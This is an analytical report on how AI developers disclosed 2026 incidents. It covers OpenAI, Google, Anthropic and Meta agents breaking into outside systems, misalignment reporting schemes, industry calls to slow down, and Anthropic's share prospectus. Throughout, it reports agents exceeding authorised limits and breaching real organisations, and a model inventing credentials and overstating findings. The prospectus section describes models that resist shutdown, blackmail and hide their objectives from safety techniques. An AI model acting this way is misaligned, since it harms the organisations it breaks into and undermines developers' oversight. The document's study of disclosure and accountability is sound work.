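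Google waited the longest to disclose its incidents. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents in September. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that the company argued the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme.

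In a bug bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays them for what they find, but none of Gemini's three targets had invited anyone. Google's argument about harm is stronger, since Google says its model stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google also says it contacted the affected companies. But a developer could use the argument about harm to keep quiet about every near miss, which is what regulators and other developers would most want to study before a serious accident. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security start-up Corridor, answered that the real problem was models going out of bounds and carrying out cyberattacks.

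The Irregular cases allow a fairer comparison than most because one fault caused all of them and the four developers apparently learned of it within days of one another. Anthropic told the public in 6 days, OpenAI and Meta took about a week, and Google took about seven weeks. Google was the slowest even though its case was the least embarrassing, since its model had stopped by itself. In Milgrom's model, outsiders hold a company's silence against it, but they could not do so here because they did not know that Google had anything to disclose.

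### Misuse by others and a company's own errors

A developer might publicise other people's misuse of its models more readily than its own mistakes, because a report about stopping foreign spies makes the company look vigilant and its product powerful, while a report about an escaped agent makes the company look careless.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The company closed the accounts and notified affected organisations during its investigation, then published a report on 13 November, about two months after detection.

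Several security specialists found the evidence thin. Anthropic named no victims and left out the technical traces that such reports usually contain. Defenders could have used these to search their networks for the same attackers and check parts of the story. Anthropic also had to correct an exaggerated claim about the attack's speed. Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. But Anthropic also wrote that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, which Anthropic would have left out of a pure advertisement. The Hugging Face breach later confirmed that agents can run most of an attack by themselves. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't verify it, because the models of July 2026 were considerably stronger.

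Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not inform the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, more than 14 months later. According to the newspaper, the executives had kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual. Like Google in 2026, OpenAI judged for itself that nothing important had happened and treated that as a reason not to disclose the incident.

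The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the suspicion, although these two cases seem to confirm it. Anthropic took about two months to disclose GTG-1002's misuse of Claude and six days to disclose its own breaches. All five lags in the table are shorter than the one for GTG-1002. There are good explanations for this other than candour. A foreign spying operation takes longer to investigate, and developers in 2026 knew that their rivals were disclosing their own incidents.

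One case of misuse is too few to show whether companies disclose misuse faster or slower than errors. If there were no difference, the misuse case would still be the slowest of the six about one time in six. The sample also includes only incidents that became public, because an undisclosed incident has no lag to measure. According to Information Age, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents by October, so the table probably covers a small share of the total.

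The regularity of companies' reporting is better evidence for the suspicion than its speed. OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since February 2024, but it had no comparable routine for reporting its own models' misbehaviour until September 2026.

### What outside investigators could verify

OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May, June and 5 July, as well as OpenAI's later discovery of its role. METR and Redwood could therefore check what the agents did during the attack, but their assignment did not cover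 what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand or how quickly managers acted. An outsider would need to know both to judge the company's candour.

Victims' records are a valuable second source because the developer doesn't control them. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events during the attack and had reconstructed much of it before OpenAI came forward. Services Australia checked its own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI hadn't mentioned in its email. Such checks work only if a victim keeps good records and knows when to look. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had seen nothing.

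Anthropic wrote in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and have some access to the models. That review would be broader than the assignment OpenAI gave, but at the end of August Anthropic was still only planning it. Google's claim that Gemini stopped on its own is as checkable as Anthropic's claims about Claude, but only if Google lets someone read the transcripts. Irregular confirmed that all the incidents had the same cause, but it is not an independent source, because it is a contractor whose clients include the developers and its own mistake was partly to blame.

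Outsiders have uncovered one incident without a developer's help. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, where they had found about 17,000 posts. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The researchers succeeded because the agents had left public traces, which outsiders would not have if an agent entered a private system.

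### OpenAI's reporting scheme

Eleven days after that admission, OpenAI announced a scheme for reporting misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited to combine several incidents in one report or to add them to the documents for a new model.

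Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, have no fixed timetable.

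OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track for complex cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach would presumably have gone there too. The scheme therefore sets firm targets for the incidents that matter least to outsiders, but none for those in which an agent breaks into someone else's system. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets the targets only if it also publishes the date an employee flagged each case.

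OpenAI released six reports with the scheme. One concerns an October 2025 test in which a model uploaded a file to the internet and then cited it as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The test took place eleven months before publication, but OpenAI says it observed all six behaviours in the previous six months, so it may have found this one long after it happened. OpenAI had told Services Australia about the Medicare breach six days earlier but left it out of the six reports, perhaps to give the agency time to repair the portal. Australian officials read about the scheme in the press and wondered whether OpenAI was about to publish their incident before they were ready.

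The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it whenever it likes. It is still better than having no rule, because critics can point to any published deadline the company misses. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching old records for similar incidents, according to Information Age. That search will keep producing bad news about the company, so it is better evidence of good intentions than an apology, even though it began only after Hugging Face had exposed the problem.

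### Reporting deadlines in California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and none of the five in the table caused any known injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies.

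In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Next Web observes that the wiki incident does not fit cleanly as either a security breach or serious harm. The outlet's article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of that attack.

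The legal deadlines are still a useful standard for judging how quickly the companies disclosed incidents. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, one day after detection, would have met Europe's five-day limit. Anthropic would have missed that limit by a day but met California's 15-day limit, and Meta probably would have met California's limit too. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to the agency, and Google would have had to report Gemini's breaches by about mid-August.

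A company can meet either deadline without telling the public anything, because the reports go to officials. California keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. Some of the developers may have reported these incidents privately and on time. Neither set of deadlines requires a developer to warn an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into, and Australia lacked that warning. Australia is now considering its own mandatory reporting rules, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome them.

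## Calls to slow down in 2026, and what the companies gave up

The Hugging Face breach was one of two reasons Dario Amodei gave in September 2026 for asking the whole AI industry to slow down. Ten weeks later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Critics think the warnings were part of the sales effort. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that they have made real sacrifices by slowing their own work. That claim is easier to test than one about what their executives believe.

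### Warnings and share sales in the same weeks

| Date in 2026 | Calls to slow down | Fundraising and products |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic (4 June) and OpenAI (8 June) raise the idea of a coordinated slowdown | Both announce confidential IPO filings, and Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman and Musk agree with him | Altman says an OpenAI listing would be "ill-advised" |
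| 22 September | None | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | None |
| 9–19 November | None | Anthropic releases two more models, then lists its shares |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits | None |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay; Altman calls for limits on superintelligence | Anthropic's shares rise 15.9% |

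In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They wanted the world to be able to pause frontier development, and expected Anthropic to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Days later, OpenAI predicted that self-improvement would arrive by March 2028. It treated this as a goal, but suggested an international body that could slow development "if necessary", according to Daily Sabah.

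By September, Amodei thought self-improvement was beginning across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

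Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk replied, "Dario is right," but outlined no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

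TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a critical programmer's blog, argues that all of this year's warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event. Most did, but launches were so frequent that this was hard to avoid. In June both companies were releasing a model about every four to six weeks. With a launch every five weeks, an essay published on a random day has about a 60% chance of falling within ten days of one.

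Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that in June both companies issued warnings, released new models and filed to go public within a fortnight. IPO filings are much rarer than model releases, so a warning that coincides with a filing is more suspicious. But OpenAI had raised the idea of a slowdown before its filing, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability.

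### The critics' case

Gary Marcus told reporters in June that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash against AI. This explanation has since become less convincing for OpenAI. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Altman's remark put off the company's listing until at least 2027, yet its executives made their most detailed proposals in November. Altman may have had other reasons to wait, since Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI commercially and a company losing ground may expect a better price later.

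Investors' behaviour doesn't clearly support Marcus either. AI-related shares fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, because investors feared that a slowdown would hurt the whole sector. But on 30 November, Anthropic's own shares rose 15.9% after Amodei announced a delay to the company's next training run. TechTrenches says that they were up about 7% that morning and that index funds had to buy the stock by the close, because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. We can't tell how much of the rise the announcement caused, but shareholders evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss.

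In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, answered that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", which is an experienced journalist's impression rather than proof. Amodei's answer is that Anthropic has kept arguing for regulation despite being accused of hype and regulatory capture for it. That does not refute Sacks, since a company pursuing regulatory capture would also keep arguing for regulation.

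Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, complains that the companies talk about distant threats when the real danger is "in the present", in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. Anthropic's June policy proposals partly address her concern about jobs, since they covered economic disruption as well as mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company has a weaker answer on concentrated power, because a limit on how fast anyone may advance could protect the companies that are already ahead.

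Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company is ahead of its competitors. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only to reassure companies that caution need not ruin them. But the head of a leading company could also favor a plan that preserves its lead, even if he had no fear of AI.

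The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they are sincere. He says that if they believe their products might cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money. Anthropic replies that stopping alone would achieve little because its rivals would carry on.

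### Why a conditional promise reveals so little

A simple game shows when Anthropic's reply is reasonable. In it, two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. The invented numbers below give one company's profit and the harm its executives expect from AI if they believe in the danger. Executives who don't believe in it care only about profit.

| | Both slow down | Only the rival slows down | Both race | Only this company slows down |
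|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (the non-believer's total) | 9 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Harm the believer expects | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| The believer's total | 8 | 7 | 2 | −3 |

A company that believes its own warnings prefers that both companies slow down. But if its rival races, it does better by racing too, because slowing down alone would cost it 6 points of profit and reduce the harm by only 1 point. A sincere company would therefore refuse to stop alone but offer to slow down if its rival did too. Anthropic took this position in June.

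Non-believers can make the same offer. If the rival accepts, their profit falls from 10 points to 9. If they think there is a 5% chance of that, the offer lowers their expected profit by 0.05 points, and a little good publicity would more than make up for it. Since both kinds of company would make the offer and refuse to slow down alone, outsiders learn almost nothing about a company's beliefs from either.

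The result depends on how much a company could reduce the expected harm by stopping alone. If a lone slowdown cut it from 8 to below 2, believers would choose it, and Newport would be right. Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by a single company "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, since it would mainly change which company was ahead. But Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's lead makes its rivals go faster, a pause by Anthropic would presumably slow them somewhat, though nobody knows by how much.

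The condition is also very hard to meet. Favaro and Clark pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. A pause would need participation from several companies in several countries, agreed rules for starting and ending it, and someone to settle disputes. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observes that none of this exists. Governments were not eager to set it up either. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, after the September essay Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

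A company can still show that it means a conditional promise by spending money or giving up secrets to bring about the condition. In June, Anthropic promised to research ways to verify a pause and to talk with its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken some steps that did not depend on anyone else.

### What each commitment cost

| Commitment | Cost to the company | Position at the start of December 2026 |
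|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks of some training | A temporary measure from the start |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | "Real", by its own account, but with no figure | OpenAI has not announced whether it has fully resumed |
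| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales from a planned October release | Shelved as of late September |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run (autumn) | At least six weeks | In force until January or later |
| Both companies admit embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | Begun, with less access than promised |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | Little, since nobody can enforce it | Voluntary |
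| Anthropic would join a verified pause; OpenAI would accept common limits | Nothing until rivals agree | Conditions unmet |

OpenAI gave up a lot by pausing work, but it did so after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In August it stopped the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that prepares its latest models for release. A broader pause followed in September, after an agent got past another restriction. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Brockman also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

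An executive who thought human extinction impossible would also have paused, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and investigations. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took its loss of control over these agents seriously, but weak evidence that its leaders fear for humanity.

OpenAI appears to have given up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But OpenAI could keep selling the model's predecessor, and businesses might not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions, so the decision made commercial sense as well as being cautious.

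Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in August, after finding its own break-ins. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Its later delay is more informative because Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said it would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He called the six-week delay substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

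TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm that the start date moved. But even TechTrenches accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Investors could read about the delay before they bought shares, which weakens the idea that Anthropic waited until it had sold them to admit it had given something up. The prospectus doesn't show that safety was the only reason for the delay, though, and an evaluator with access to internal schedules could judge better.

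The delay is also small compared with how much faster Anthropic has become. METR, an independent evaluator, spent August to October studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). A company that made no progress for six weeks but moved at double speed for the rest of the year would still advance about 1.8 times as far as it had the year before. Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan.

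Anthropic also agreed to $517 billion of computing contracts in the 11 months to August, according to Randall. Much of that capacity may serve customers rather than train models, so the contracts do not contradict the call for pacing, but they give the company a reason to keep growing. Gil Luria, a stock analyst, said investors would worry about a slowdown only if the companies gave up their listings, stopped adding computing power and stopped training. OpenAI had postponed a listing and paused some training, and Anthropic had postponed one training run, but neither company had promised the halt Luria described.

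Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule exempts safety research. Since the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research, Anthropic can decide how much the rule restricts it. TechTrenches notes that the company has not said anyone will check compliance.

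### Cheap commitments that outsiders can use

A developer gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping a training run, so admitting them is weak evidence that it believes its own warnings about risk. It could still be the most useful of the commitments, because evaluators who see schedules, training records and internal messages can check whether the developer is keeping the ones that require larger sacrifices. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

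By 30 November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but writes that the evaluators are not getting the full access employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR faced a similar restriction when it published its findings about Anthropic's speed. According to TechTrenches, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Competitors would like to read that evidence, but readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgement.

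Outsiders could learn even less about the signatories from the White House accord. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". It relies on self-regulation, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standards*. Meta and Nvidia signed alongside the companies whose leaders had warned of extinction, so a signature does not show whether a company's leaders believe in that risk.

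OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree on limits that none would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say what the limit should be or when it would start.

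Outsiders can check a perplexity score, whereas promises of caution usually give them no number to check. But the score depends on the text, so every developer would have to take the same test, and a developer close to the limit would have a reason to submit a version of its model that scored worse. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on the measure without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is a modest sacrifice, since competitors could learn from what it publishes.

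Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future. They set no threshold or date, and until someone defines what losing control means, OpenAI can keep this promise without changing what it does.

### Two older promises

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

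Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it closed the team to spread the work across its other research groups, and Altman acknowledged that the company had much more to do on safety, but neither statement explained the shortfall in computing power.

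The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people remember it as a fifth of the company's total. If that total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise with a fairly small share of its computing power, which makes its apparent failure more damaging. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so the company might argue that it still has time. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge because it never published how it divided its computing power.

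In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise unilaterally. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

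Anthropic explained that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the believer's reasoning in the two-company game, and Anthropic could have applied it in 2023, when it made the promise without conditions. In the meantime, the company had gained a reputation for caution. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while the models are weak but hard once they approach the threshold, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as they became much stronger.

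Two facts soften this criticism. Anthropic announced the change openly, whereas OpenAI let its pledge lapse without saying so. Amodei also later said that Anthropic had held back Mythos from that February until June, giving up much of a several-month lead, although a shortage of computing capacity may also have contributed to the delay.

Amodei has since returned to a promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether it had reached that point, and Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would know.

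### Asking for a law

A law could solve the problem that makes conditional promises empty, because it would bind the rival too. In the two-company game, a company that believes in the risk would want such a law, while one that doesn't would want it only if it expected the law to protect its lead. The laws a company asks for are therefore better evidence of what it believes than its offer to slow down if others do.

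In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent audits, embedded evaluators and the power to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. He wrote that federal law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further.

TechTrenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff, which Politico reported on in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting, possibly including parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.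 Two days after either the full draft leaked or Politico's story appeared (the post's dates are ambiguous), an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state laws.

TechTrenches trusts the draft more than the essay as a guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote the draft for people who might act on it. That is a good rule for reading lobbying, but Anthropic may have asked in October for what it thought could pass. At the time, Trump opposed broad restrictions on AI and his party controlled Congress. A stricter law became easier to imagine after the Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. A bill containing the 60-to-90-day wait would be stronger evidence that the company wants the limit, but Amodei's essay named no bill text, sponsor or committee.

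## Anthropic's share prospectus and what employees say

Anthropic also had to describe the dangers of AI to the people buying its shares, who can sue if the description misleads them. In its prospectus (Form S-1), published on 26 October 2026, the company devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, where it told investors that advanced AI might threaten the existence of humanity.

Amodei had publicly warned in September about many of the dangers listed in the prospectus, and several employees had described them in their own words. Comparing the three accounts gives a rough test of whether the company's executives exaggerate or understate their fears.

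### What Anthropic told investors

In the sentence of its prospectus that made the headlines, Anthropic writes that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. In it, Anthropic gives no probability or date and does not state whether its management shares the concern.

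Anthropic was more direct about risks closer to the present. It told investors that its safeguards were "incomplete", that people had already bypassed them, and that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail" to keep running. It also warned that models that help build their successors might pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

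A less obvious problem is that Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives. The company said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

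Anthropic told investors that it expects its public positions on AI safety and regulation to carry political risks that could also hurt them, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site that cites Politico. The company listed investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that might affect its staff.

Some of this had already happened. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

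A company that used safety purely as marketing would not expect to lose government business over it. But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so it does not show that warning of extinction hurts a company's business. Safety can also be a selling point while it is a political liability. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* reports that Anthropic told investors, in a draft that Reuters saw in September, that it believed the market "will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI.

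### Why the law rewards a long list

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a prospectus to cover the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, calls for a concise discussion. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long risk sections by requiring a short summary for any over 15 pages, and Anthropic's risk section is six times that length.

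Companies write long risk sections because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out a fact that investors needed. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Someone who sues over an essay or a television interview usually has to prove that the speaker intended to mislead or was reckless.

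Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price halved and a court found the prospectus misleading, buyers could claim up to $41.50 a share, or about $41 billion, less any part of the fall that the company could trace to other causes. The investment firm Truist studied 32 of the biggest ever share offerings and found that in more than half, the share price fell by at least 50% at some point in the first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a repost of a CBS report.

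Lawyers include nearly every risk in a prospectus because another warning adds only a few lines, and leaving one out might cost billions. Anthropic's list covers the loss of key staff, local opposition to data centres and the possibility that its models are sentient. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts the risk section at more than 70,000 words. The sentence about existential risk makes up less than a thousandth of it.

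| Document | Total pages | Pages on risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, September 2026 | 261 | 80 | 31% |
| Anthropic's public filing, October 2026 | 335 | 93 | 28% |
| SpaceX's prospectus, 2026 | 277 | 38 | 14% |

SpaceX's risk section was less than half as long as the one in Anthropic's draft, by the figures in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Yet SpaceX owns xAI, and Musk has warned about extinction for longer than Amodei has. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX is also a rocket company, but the length of the list is clearly a poor measure of how worried the chief executive is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

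Putting a warning in a prospectus exposes a company to little more legal risk than giving one in a speech. The law punishes a company for hiding a danger, but an investor has little reason to sue over a danger that the company described and that never arrived. The State of AI, a little-known website, was therefore only half right when it argued before the filing that Anthropic had faced few consequences for talking about existential risk, and that this would change once directors had to sign their names to such talk. Reassurances do become legally risky in a prospectus. If Anthropic had written there that it could control its future models, the statement would have been more credible than the same one in an interview.

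The law also makes admissions about the past and present more informative than predictions. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent, had misled them by describing security failures as something that might happen when it had already found one. Companies have since had good reason to disclose what has already gone wrong. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and a court could test the claim that they have already been circumvented.

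Anthropic was less careful about blackmail, if IBTimes UK describes the passage correctly. The outlet reports that the company presented blackmail as a concern about advanced future systems and did not claim that Claude behaves this way now. But Anthropic had reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a test built around a fictional company. The lawyers may have written only about future systems because the test had no real victim. Even so, the passage was less informative than Anthropic's own research.

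### The prospectus beside Amodei's warnings

Amodei's September warnings and the prospectus cover several of the same dangers. The table uses the prospectus passages quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

| Danger | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
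| Agents that act on their own | They could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet |
| AI that builds better AI | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry |
| Safety work falling behind | This could cause "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" | An extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" |

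The last of Amodei's remarks comes from his essay, which Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are similar in substance to Amodei's, but only Amodei gives dates. He worries about harm to the world, while the prospectus describes nearly every danger as leading to damage to Anthropic's reputation, finances or operations. It does so because the SEC asks companies to explain how a risk affects the investment.

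The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger from AI "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and that it treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that the company understated how much it would sacrifice for safety.

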